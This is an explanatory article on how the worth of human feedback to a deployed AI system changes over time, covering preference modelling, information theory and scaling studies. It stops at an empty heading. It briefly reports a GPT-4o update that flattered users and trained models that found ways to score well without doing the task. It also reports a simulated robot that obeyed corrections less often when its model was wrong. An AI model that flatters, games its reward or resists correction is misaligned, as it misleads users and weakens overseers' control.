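# How the value of human feedback changes over the lifetime of a deployed AI system

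## What does a piece of human feedback tell a learning system?

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgment a person makes of an AI system's behaviour that developers use to change or supervise the system. It may be a choice between two answers, a thumbs-up, an edit to a draft, permission to run a command, or a press of the stop button. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers rely on it for goals that are hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a kind reply to a worried patient, but most people can say which of two replies they would rather receive. The learner is the AI system whose behaviour or beliefs the feedback changes, and the overseer is the person or group who gives the feedback.

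A system in wide use may collect such judgments for years, changing as it does. The thousandth judgment on the same kind of question is unlikely to teach it as much as the first did. That judgment may still be useful for other reasons, depending on what information it provides and who receives it.

### Comparisons, ratings, edits and interruptions

Before a system's release, much of the feedback comes from paid annotators who compare outputs. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes how developers buy these comparisons. A typical contract runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. In each task an annotator reads two responses to one prompt and marks, perhaps on a five-point scale, which is better and by how much. Training often discards the margin and keeps only which response won. Both responses may be wrong, in which case the comparison records which was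 less wrong. Developers also want comparisons between outputs of the model they are about to train, or of a close relative, because writing patterns differ between model families. A set of comparisons therefore becomes less useful as the model changes, even if people's preferences stay the same.

After release, users take over much of the judging, unpaid and often without noticing. Chat services show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or occasionally two answers side by side. Cursor, which makes a code editor, learns from which suggestions programmers accept and reject; its suggestion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into training rewards and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. The measures it reports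 include whether the model's edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

A user who edits a draft gives a learning system more information than a vote would. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) interpret a single edit in three ways. The user prefers the new text to the old, the new text is an example of what the model should have written, and the amount of rewriting is something to minimize. In their tests with simulated users, a method that combined these interpretations did better than methods that used only one. They expect edits to be of reasonable quality because the user needs the result, whereas developers must pay annotators and usually check their work. An unchanged draft is ambiguous because it counts as zero rewriting whether the user was satisfied or never read it.

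People also give feedback in ordinary conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looks for it in the messages that users send after an answer, and its subtitle describes it as a noisy learning signal. One user wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which mixes praise with a complaint. But users can name a specific fault in words, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models tried to improve answers that contained deliberate faults, and they repaired fewer of them without the user's feedback. Yet a judge that compared the revised answers in pairs still tended to prefer the versions written without feedback. On data from real users, this held for both the larger and the smaller model. A judgment of a whole answer can apparently conflict with a complaint about one part of it.

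A learner that acts as well as talks can also receive feedback through approvals and interruptions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, an automated check took over most of these approvals on individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users can also interrupt the agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives common reasons, which the company's model, Claude, identified from a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. These interruptions are all corrections in the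 broad sense that they stop what the learner was going to do, but some happen when the learner has done nothing wrong.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) interpret every such act as a choice from a set of options. The better a person thinks the behaviour an option leads to, the more likely they are to choose it. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can compare stopping immediately with carrying on. By Bayes' rule, it should give more credence to every account of the person's wishes on which stopping was better. Leaving the robot alone is also a choice if the person was watching.

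This reading fails if the learner assumes the wrong set of options, and often nobody states them. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. A person who gives a thumbs-down is then comparing the behaviour with an expectation that the learner may never have observed. Jeon and colleagues also tested which kind of feedback a robot should ask for, and in their environments the best kind changed as the robot learned. Demonstrations, in which a person shows how to do the task, were best while the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustments.

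### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers can turn comparisons into a number that a training process can raise. They train a preference model, or reward model, to give every response a score, and they read the difference between two scores as a probability. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses and e is about 2.718.

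A patient asks a dental clinic's AI assistant to move an appointment. Reply A offers two new times, and reply B gives the clinic's phone number. If the preference model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the same holds for any added amount that depends only on the prompt. A score therefore shows how a reply compares with other replies to the same message, but it doesn't establish that the reply is good.

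Training adjusts the preference model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Differentiating this loss shows that each comparison pushes the score gap toward the annotator's choice with a strength of 1 − P. If the model gives A a probability of 73%, a vote for A gives a push of 0.27, and a vote for B gives a push of 0.73 in the other direction. If more training widens the gap to 4, the model gives A a probability of 98%. Another vote for A then gives a push of only 0.018, about a fifteenth of the earlier one, while a vote for B gives a push of 0.98.

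The finished preference model then trains the learner. The learner writes responses, the preference model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a restraint this process would favour whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the annotators compared. So developers charge the learner for moving away from the model it started as, and training maximises

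average score − β × drift from the starting model

where β sets the price of drift and the drift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Zhao derives the best possible result: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If the clinic's assistant began by writing replies A and B equally often, then with β = 1 it ends up writing A about 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to one. The annotators' leaning towards A was mild, and a low price on drift has turned it into a fixed habit.

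Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses the same solution to write the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the learner's own probabilities, so developers can train the learner on the comparisons without a separate preference model. Both methods use a finite set of comparisons as a proxy for what people want. Lambert places preference training alongside two other stages in making a modern language model: fine-tuning on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

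### Teaching and checking

When the clinic's receptionist reads a reply before it goes out, the assistant may learn from her verdict if someone adds it to the training data. Her review also keeps bad replies from reaching patients and lets the clinic see how often the assistant writes them.

Feedback teaches a learner little once the learner can predict the verdict, but it can remain useful as a check for much longer. A check informs the overseer, who starts from a different state of knowledge. The clinic's manager has no direct view of what the assistant has learned, so a verdict that the assistant could have predicted with near certainty may still be news to the manager.

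Feedback can also fail as a check on a system while it is still teaching the system. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before launch, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, but its measures in such trials include the same kind of thumbs ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the users' approval and began to withdraw it within days.

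Users' approval had helped to train the model and then counted in its favour when it was tested. A good result in the trial was weak evidence, because training had already pushed the model towards answers that win approval. Jackson and colleagues separate training from testing more fully. They train Composer on users' responses, but test each new version with a separate set of evaluations before releasing it.

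### How much an answer can tell

Information theory puts a ceiling on what an answer can tell anyone. If an overseer says yes with probability p, the entropy of the answer, which is its average surprise in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose the assistant asks the receptionist "Shall I send this?" and she says yes half the time. Each answer carries one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry on average. If she says yes 97% of the time, an answer carries about 0.19 bits on average, because a yes carries only 0.04 bits and a no, which carries about 5, comes only 3% of the time. About five such answers carry as much information as one answer to an evenly balanced question. The 97% figure is realistic, since Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

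Entropy measures how surprising an answer is, not how useful it is. If the receptionist answered by tossing a coin, each answer would carry a full bit of entropy but no information about what the system is trying to learn. An answer is useful to the extent that it reduces the system's uncertainty about what it is trying to learn (the information gain) and thereby improves its decisions (the value of information). One rare "no" that keeps a patient from getting wrong advice about a painkiller may be worth more than a great many answers about the wording of greetings.

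For checking there is a sharper test. An approval is evidence of good behaviour only if the overseer approves good behaviour more often than bad. The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds that the behaviour was good:

odds after approval = odds before × P(approve | good) / P(approve | bad)

Suppose 95 of every 100 replies the assistant writes are good and 5 are bad. A careful receptionist approves all the good ones and misses 2 of the bad ones, so she approves 97 in all. Her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, which raises the odds that a reply is good from 19:1 to 47.5:1. About 2% of the replies she approves are bad, compared with 5% before review. A careless colleague approves 97 replies in 100 without reading any. His approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, and 5% of the replies he approves are still bad. The two have the same approval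 rate and the same entropy, so a manager who sees only the rate cannot tell them apart.

The ratio can also fall below 1. OpenAI noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. If a flattering falsehood is more likely to get a thumbs-up than an honest answer is, a thumbs-up is evidence against the answer that received it. Similarly, an overseer's silence is evidence that the learner is behaving well only if the overseer would have been more likely to interrupt worse behaviour.

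The clinic now trains the assistant on the careful receptionist's verdicts until it writes good replies in place of the three bad ones she used to catch. Of every 100 replies, 98 are now good and 2 are bad, and she approves them all. Patients are better off, but her approval no longer helps distinguish good replies from bad ones. Her ratio has dropped to 1, although she reads as carefully as ever, because the training has removed the errors she could catch.

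A long run of approvals is therefore hard to interpret, and feedback can lose its value for several reasons. The learner may already be able to predict the overseer's verdict, so the verdict adds little information, though it may still be reassuring. The answers may be noisy or repetitive, so another annotator adds a random vote or repeats earlier answers. The learner may have optimised for the answer itself, as the clinic's assistant did by accident, so approval no longer separates good behaviour from bad. Or the overseer may have clicked "approve" so often that they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

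## How fast should the value of feedback fall in theory?

Even if the overseer stays attentive and the learner updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, feedback loses value because the learner has already had some. How fast its value falls depends on whether we measure it in bits of information or in better decisions, and the two measures can differ by a factor of millions.

### Bits and better decisions

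Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, define information gain as mutual information: the entropy of the learner's beliefs before the answer, minus their average entropy afterwards. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also start from the answer and subtract the entropy it would still have for someone who knew the truth:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the truth)

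The careful receptionist approves all 95 good replies in every 100 and 2 of the 5 bad ones, so her verdicts have an entropy of 0.194 bits. Someone who knew which replies were good could predict her verdict on those with certainty, but her verdict on the bad ones, which she approves 40% of the time, would still have an entropy of 0.97 bits. Only 5% of replies are bad, so the remaining entropy averages a little under 0.05 bits per reply. Subtracting that from 0.194 leaves nearly 0.15 bits of information about whether a reply is good in each of her verdicts, compared with none in her careless colleague's.

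The value of information is how much better a result the learner can expect if it decides after hearing the answer instead of deciding now. Suppose a good reply earns the clinic 1 point, a bad one loses it 10, and a reply that never goes out counts as 0. Sending all of a hundred replies, 95 good and 5 bad, yields 95 − 50 = 45 points. Sending only those the careful receptionist approves, 95 good and 2 bad, yields 95 − 20 = 75, so her verdicts are worth 30 points. If a bad reply lost only 1 point, the totals would be 90 and 93, and her verdicts would be worth 3 points, even though the information gain would be the same.

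In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the result an ideal decision-maker can expect. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces its ancestry through Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work on the value of samples (1961) to Hosiasson's paper of 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The idea is simple. Someone who has heard the answer can pick the best action for that answer. She can also ignore the answer and do what she would have done anyway, so hearing it leaves her no worse off on average. In symbols,

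Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k)

where f(a, k) is the expected utility of action a if the answer is k, multiplied by the probability of k. The two sides are equal when one action is best whatever the answer, and then the answer is worth nothing. If the clinic's rules dictate the greeting on every message, the receptionist's choice between two greetings may carry a full bit about her taste, but it cannot improve a single message.

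The theorem is about expected value, so a particular answer may still mislead. It also does not account for the receptionist's time, and it applies only to a decision-maker with exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that a chance lies between 20% and 60%.

Bits and value coincide for one kind of decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) measures uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects when acting as well as its beliefs allow. That expected loss is the entropy if the task is to state a probability and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. A preference model trained on the −ln P loss has a task of this kind, but the assistant that uses the model's scores to write to patients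 does not.

### One quantity, many labels

A simple learning problem shows the basic rate at which feedback loses value. A learner estimates a single number θ, such as how much more patients like replies that offer new appointment times than replies that give the phone number. Its initial belief about θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each label equals θ plus independent noise, also with variance 1.

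For bell curves, precision (one divided by the variance) simply adds up. The initial belief contributes 1 and each label contributes 1, so after n labels the variance is 1/(n + 1). The entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, and the next label therefore brings

½ log₂((n + 2)/(n + 1)) bits

For large n, the nth label adds about 1/(2n) nats (natural-logarithm units, each about 1.44 bits) of information. The first n labels add ½ log₂(n + 1) bits in total, so the first 9 add about 1.66 bits, the next 90 add another 1.66, and the next 900 add another 1.66.

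Suppose the learner must now choose between offering new times, which earns θ points, and giving the phone number, which earns 0. It should offer new times whenever its estimate of θ is above zero. If it knew θ exactly, it would earn about 0.40 points per choice on average. With n labels, it would average about 0.40 × √(n/(n + 1)).

| Labels already seen | Information gain of the next label (bits) | Expected improvement in the choice (points) |
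|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.069 | 0.0019 |
| 99 | 0.0072 | 0.00002 |

The decision value of each new label falls roughly as 1/n², much faster than the information it adds in bits, which falls as 1/n. A late label moves the estimate only slightly, and the estimate is rarely close enough to zero for that to change the choice. The first label provides 71% of the value of perfect knowledge.

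These values are in points per choice, and a deployed system makes the same choice many times. If the assistant will write 50,000 such replies, the hundredth label is worth about one point in total. A clinic might well pay for that label, and a company with millions of users could justify buying far more than a hundred.

The value of a label also varies widely around the averages in the table. The tenth label always carries 0.069 bits, but it is worth 0.038 points if the estimate after the first nine is exactly 0, because it is then certain to tip the choice one way or the other, and about a billionth of a point if that estimate is 0.5.

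But ten more labels together would be worth about a thousandth of a point to the learner whose estimate is 0.5. That is hundreds of thousands of times the value of one label, because ten can overturn the estimate, which almost always takes more than one. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes this pattern as an S-curve, and recommends judging a repeated experiment by the number of repetitions that gives the highest average value per repetition. Someone who valued labels one at a time would stop collecting them too early.

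Economists have known since a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that the value of information need not show diminishing returns. Whether it does depends largely on how one measures the amount of information, according to Whitmeyer (2024) in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. He measures it by how far the evidence should move a person's beliefs on average. If the person gets the most useful evidence of each size, returns never increase and even the smallest amount is worth something, but small amounts of the least useful evidence are almost always worthless. So a small budget is best spent on evidence that seldom surprises anyone but settles the question when it does, like the receptionist's rare "no" to wrong advice about a painkiller.

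### Many things to learn at once

A real learner has more than one number to estimate. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, restates a result that he credits to Clarke and Barron (1990). In a well-behaved model with d parameters, the total information from n labels is

(d/2) ln n + a constant

in nats, so the next label brings about d/(2n). "Well-behaved" means, among other things, that the labels are independent once the parameters are given, that the data can tell different parameter values apart, and that the number of parameters stays the same as labels arrive.

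The information gained from the next label therefore depends on the number of labels per parameter. At ten labels per parameter, the next label adds about 0.07 bits, whether the model has one parameter or a thousand. Each doubling of the data adds half a bit per parameter but takes twice as many new labels as the one before.

The nominal number of parameters may be a poor guide to d. Banerjee points out that a regression with thousands of coefficients may learn much about only a few combinations of them, so he defines an effective dimension, the total information divided by ½ ln n. In some models with infinitely many parameters, the total information grows as a power of n instead of logarithmically. If it grew as the square root of n, a hundredfold increase in labels would reduce the value of the next one only tenfold. The 1/n rule is therefore a benchmark, and a large neural network could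 depart from it in either direction.

Nor do labels on one subject use up the value of labels on another. Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studies learners that start from a fixed dataset and then gather more data by acting. In his linear model an observation brings

½ ln(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

nats, where φ lists the features of the new case and Λ is a matrix that combines the initial belief with the features of the cases already seen. The term φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is the learner's remaining variance about that particular kind of case. Suppose the clinic's assistant has 999 labels on appointments and one on prescriptions, and that the two subjects have nothing in common. The next appointment label brings 0.0007 bits and the next prescription label 0.29, about four hundred times as much. A deployed system that meets new kinds of request therefore keeps returning to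 the steep part of the curve, provided someone labels the new cases.

### Why a close call can teach little

An answer can be hard to predict for two different reasons, so the learner should not choose questions by unpredictability alone.

Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to the next patient preferring each of two greetings. It may do so because its model assumes that nine patients in ten share a preference, but it has no data on which greeting they prefer. The next patient's answer then has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 would remain if the majority's preference were known, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. The even odds could instead come from a thousand earlier votes that split equally. The next answer still has an entropy of about 1 bit, but nearly all of that would remain even if the exact share of patients who prefer each greeting were known, so the information gain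 is about 0.0007 bits.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. The rest is aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the answers themselves, or label noise. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, conjectured that epistemic uncertainty is the better guide to which labels are useful, and reported promising experiments. A preference model that outputs only one probability cannot distinguish the two, because a prediction of 50% could come from either.

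Close calls are sometimes the right pairs to ask about. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to predict which of two responses people prefer, so they use the range that probably contains the true difference between the scores. If the whole range is above zero, the winner is clear and more labels are unnecessary, even if the range is wide. A narrow range that includes zero still leaves the winner in doubt, so their method concentrates labels on near-ties of this kind. The method assumes that every pair has a winner, however slight the margin, and could keep requesting labels forever on an exact tie.

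The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model. If older patients like one greeting and younger patients the other, a learner that ignores age will treat an even split as noise, while one that uses age can learn the pattern. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that describing cases in more detail can reduce the apparent noise but increase the epistemic uncertainty, because a more detailed model needs more data. So when a learner classes its remaining uncertainty as noise, this means only that its current model cannot reduce that uncertainty.

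### If preferences keep moving

So far θ has stayed still. Now let it drift, so that between one label and the next it takes a random step with variance q. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the standard calculation for this case, the Kalman filter. If the learner's variance before a label is P, the label reduces it to P/(P + 1), and the drift then adds q. The variance settles where the two effects cancel:

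P = P/(P + 1) + q

With q = 0.01, the variance P settles near 0.105. Each label cuts it to about 0.095, and drift then restores it. The information gain per label therefore stays at ½ log₂(1.105), or about 0.072 bits. With a fixed θ, the learner would reach this level of uncertainty after only eight or nine labels. With drift, even a learner that has collected a million labels is no more certain, because the old ones describe preferences that people no longer hold. Its best estimate gives half the total weight to the latest seven labels.

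For small q, the information per label settles at a level proportional to the square root of q, so if drift is a hundred times slower, each label still carries a tenth as much information. The relevant drift is the change between one label and the next, which depends on how often people give labels. If the clinic collects labels ten times as often while its patients' tastes change at the same pace, each label carries about a third as much information, and the clinic learns about three times as much per month. How much human standards actually drift has to be measured, but in this model any steady drift keeps the information per label from falling to zero.

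The value of feedback may still fall when people's judgments change, because those changes may not affect what the learner should do. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Min and Russo (2023) study a decision-maker who must keep choosing while conditions change. They show that an upper bound on its long-run average loss, compared with always making the best choice, depends on how unpredictably the best choice changes. In one of their simulations, a fast disturbance moved the rewards of two options together while slower disturbances moved each separately. The best option changed only five times in 1,000 periods. The performance of the algorithms they tried depended on the slow, separate changes and hardly at all on the fast, shared one. Similarly, if patients grow more irritable every winter and rate all messages lower, learning about their change in mood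 would help the assistant very little in choosing which message to send.

Information also has to last long enough to be useful. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) treats information as valuable only if it helps predict future rewards. Feedback on a holiday greeting, given on the last day of the holidays, may be informative, but the system won't face that choice again for a year.

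### When the model is wrong

These results hold for a learner that has the right model, receives independent labels and estimates its uncertainty accurately. Labels are not independent when annotators share a mistake. If a tenth of the noise variance comes from an error they all share, any number of their labels will give the learner no more information about θ than ten independent labels would.

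A wrong model does more damage because it also distorts the learner's estimate of how much it has left to learn. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generates the data. Suppose half the clinic's patients prefer brief replies (θ = 1) and half prefer detailed ones (θ = −1), but the assistant's model has one θ for everybody. After 99 labels, its estimate is near 0 and its stated variance is 0.01. The variance in this model depends only on the number of labels, so it would be the same whatever the labels were. The assistant therefore calculates that the next label is worth 0.007 bits, and it treats the two styles as equally good. If it matched the style to the patient, it would gain half a point per reply on average.

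The labels have a variance of about 2, while the model predicts about 1, which is a warning that the model may be wrong. But a learner that also estimates the noise from its data will attribute the extra variance to noise, and the mismatch will disappear. A developer would then have to look for a pattern in the errors, for instance by checking whether the patient's age predicts them.

Abdulsamad and colleagues show that the problem also affects which questions the learner chooses. The learner uses its model to predict both the answers and what it would learn from them, so if the model is wrong, it can choose questions that look informative but teach it little. They address this by planning for the worst case within a set distance of the model. In practice, the learner raises the likelihood of each label to a power α between 0 and 1 before it updates. In the one-number example, α = 0.5 would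 make 100 labels count as 50. New labels can then correct the learner's estimates for longer, but its developers must choose α before they see the data, and discounting the labels will not make the assistant take age into account.

Even a correct model can misjudge how much is left to learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this in very simple problems, where the learner could update exactly and was guaranteed to reach the truth eventually. With few observations, its estimate of how much its predictions would eventually improve could be far off, because it had to predict future data from the little it had learned so far. The errors shrank as data accumulated. They conclude that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that people need to test its predictions against outside evidence.

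Overconfidence of this kind can also affect whether a learner accepts correction. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then decides whether to follow the next one. The robot obeyed less often than it should have when its model left out features the person cared about. Including irrelevant extra features in the model made the robot obey more often, and it still did better than a robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend the more complex model if the aim is to err on the side of obedience.

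## Do preference models stop improving as labels accumulate?

In a well-behaved statistical model, the information gained from the next label falls as 1/n, where n is the number of labels already collected. Preference models are large neural networks that learn from fallible votes, so developers have had to measure how much extra labels help. In most of their measurements, performance keeps improving as labels are added, but more and more slowly. In some, it levels off early, often because of the kind of label or the choice of test rather than the number of labels.

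### Llama 2 and its million comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained a family of chat models with human comparisons. Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. The total is about eight times the size of OpenAI's set of summary comparisons (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020). Annotators wrote their own prompts and rated the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The last rating also covered "unsure".

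Meta trained preference models of several sizes on increasing amounts of this data. Larger models were more accurate with the same number of labels, and accuracy was still rising when all the data had been used.

The share of comparisons rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply from batch to batch, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the model's improvement. Meta retrained the chat model as labels came in and used the newer versions to write the next responses, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

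Suppose the clinic's assistant used to write pairs of replies whose scores differed by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would pick the better reply 73% of the time. If the typical difference falls to 0.1 after training, they pick it 52.5% of the time. Identifying the better reply with the same confidence then takes roughly a hundred times as many votes, and choosing it raises the score by only a tenth as much. The annotators judge as well as before, but their votes are less informative because the assistant's replies now differ less in quality.

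The same effect makes accuracy figures hard to read. Meta's final preference model for helpfulness agreed with annotators far more often on clear cases than on close ones:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Agreement of the preference model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

On a test set split evenly between the top and bottom ratings, this model would score 68%. On one with nine close calls for every clear case, it would score 57%. A developer who tested each week's preference model on that week's pairs could therefore see accuracy fall even as the model improved.

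Meta worked against the decay by drawing the two responses from different model variants and by asking annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. Some of the later labelling served to maintain the preference model rather than improve it, because old comparisons become less useful as the chat model changes.

### How slowly the gains shrink

It is hard to get a clean curve from data that changed every week. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, kept the conditions fixed. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, instead of annotators, to label 300,000 pairs of responses. They then trained much smaller preference models on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. To test each small model, they had it score up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, then looked up the large model's score for the response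 it rated highest.

The best gain they could achieve with M comparisons closely followed the curve

gain = a + b√(ln M)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For the smallest preference model, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

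On this curve, going from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 yields about three quarters as much improvement as going from 600 to 1,200. But it takes 250 times as many new labels, so each one adds less than one three-hundredth as much. Performance therefore rises steadily when plotted against the number of doublings but appears to level off when plotted against annotation cost.

Aouad and colleagues explain the curve by comparing the task to picking the best item from a pile. Suppose the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of 100 responses is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, of which only a fraction p will suit any given prompt. The average gain therefore cannot exceed

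σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

however cleverly the developer uses the labels. The gain also cannot exceed σ√(2K) if the learner may drift at most K nats from its starting model. The lower of these two limits applies, so the number of labels determines how much drift is useful. A hundred times as many comparisons justify about 4.6 more nats. Beyond that point, further training may raise the preference model's score without making the responses any better.

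This decline is slower than the one for a learner that estimates a single number, where every label refines the same estimate and the decision value of the next label falls as 1/n². Each comparison used to train a preference model adds new responses to the data, and the gain per label falls only slightly faster than 1/M.

The large reward model's preferences are consistent, which makes them easier to learn than those of a crowd of people. Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The curve kept its shape but fit the data a little less closely. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

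### A better preference model and a better assistant

More labels could improve the preference model's accuracy, the quality of the system trained on its scores, and performance on kinds of task that the labels never covered, but these do not all improve together.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) studied all three in *Does RLHF Scale?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), using models of 9 to 200 billion parameters. To test how data affects the reward model, they used 11,000 mathematics questions and varied the number of questions and the number of solutions per question, from 5 to 40. Each label recorded whether a solution was correct, so this part of the study does not measure human preferences. The reward model then picked the best of up to 64 solutions to new problems, and it generally improved with more training data. For the same number of labels, adding questions helped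 more than adding solutions to the same questions, and the advantage was larger when the reward model had more solutions to choose from. This fits the theory, in which a label on an unfamiliar kind of case provides more information than another label on a familiar one.

The system trained on the reward model's scores levelled off much sooner. When Hou and colleagues trained it on more than 200,000 prompts, its reward kept climbing, but its results on most reasoning tests rose quickly at first and then barely moved. Generating more responses to each prompt helped a little. With the 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 before this training to 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. Larger systems also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests was 4.4% for a system with 9 billion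 parameters and 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

A fixed reward model did all the scoring, so the extra prompts added no new human judgments. The plateau therefore measures how much a developer can gain from one reward model, and more labels might still have raised it. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limited the system. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) focus on two obstacles: models in training find ways to score well without doing the task, and their responses become less varied. They got better results by selecting harder prompts and training on mathematics and code first. Of the scoring methods they compared, programs that check the answer were the hardest to fool.

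The gains were erratic on unfamiliar kinds of task. Hou and colleagues found that reward models trained on labels for every step of a mathematical solution beat those trained only on final answers when tested on mathematics. There were no step labels for coding or science questions. The smaller step-trained model did better on code and worse on science, and the larger one did the reverse.

The pattern is clearer in a much larger dataset. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into 15 million preference pairs, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them, and tested the models on data from other sources. On answers written to mislead, such as polished replies with a factual error, models of every size kept improving as the training data grew. On the six tests of questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved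 on every one, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest improved on none. On tests of which answers people or AI judges simply liked better, more data helped none of the models and sometimes made them worse.

Gains on taste may seem to have stopped here partly because judges want different things. Early in training, the model favoured longer answers. It correctly predicted voters' choices in 82% of the pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but in only 57% of those where they had chosen the shorter one. Most of the later progress came on pairs where the shorter answer had won. As the model stopped relying on length, it agreed less with judges who still favoured long answers. When the 72-billion-parameter model picked responses for two chat benchmarks, its results on Alpaca Eval, where scores tracked length closely,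 peaked after 0.6 million training pairs. Its results on Arena Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to value concision, kept improving until 10 million.

Length is only part of the explanation. After Wang and colleagues adjusted the results for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of the taste tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. They suspect that the preferences of StackExchange voters and the test judges conflict in other ways too. Disagreement among the judges may also limit how high any model can score.

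Even so, the votes made later human labels more useful. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 careful human comparisons. It scored 78.9% on a test of well-written wrong answers, or 86.6% if it had first learned from the forum votes. With a public set of some 800,000 comparisons, the score was 83.4% without the votes and 85.7% with them. On this test, once the model had learned from the votes, the small set of careful comparisons gave a slightly higher score than a set more than a hundred times as large.

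### Do human labels run out first?

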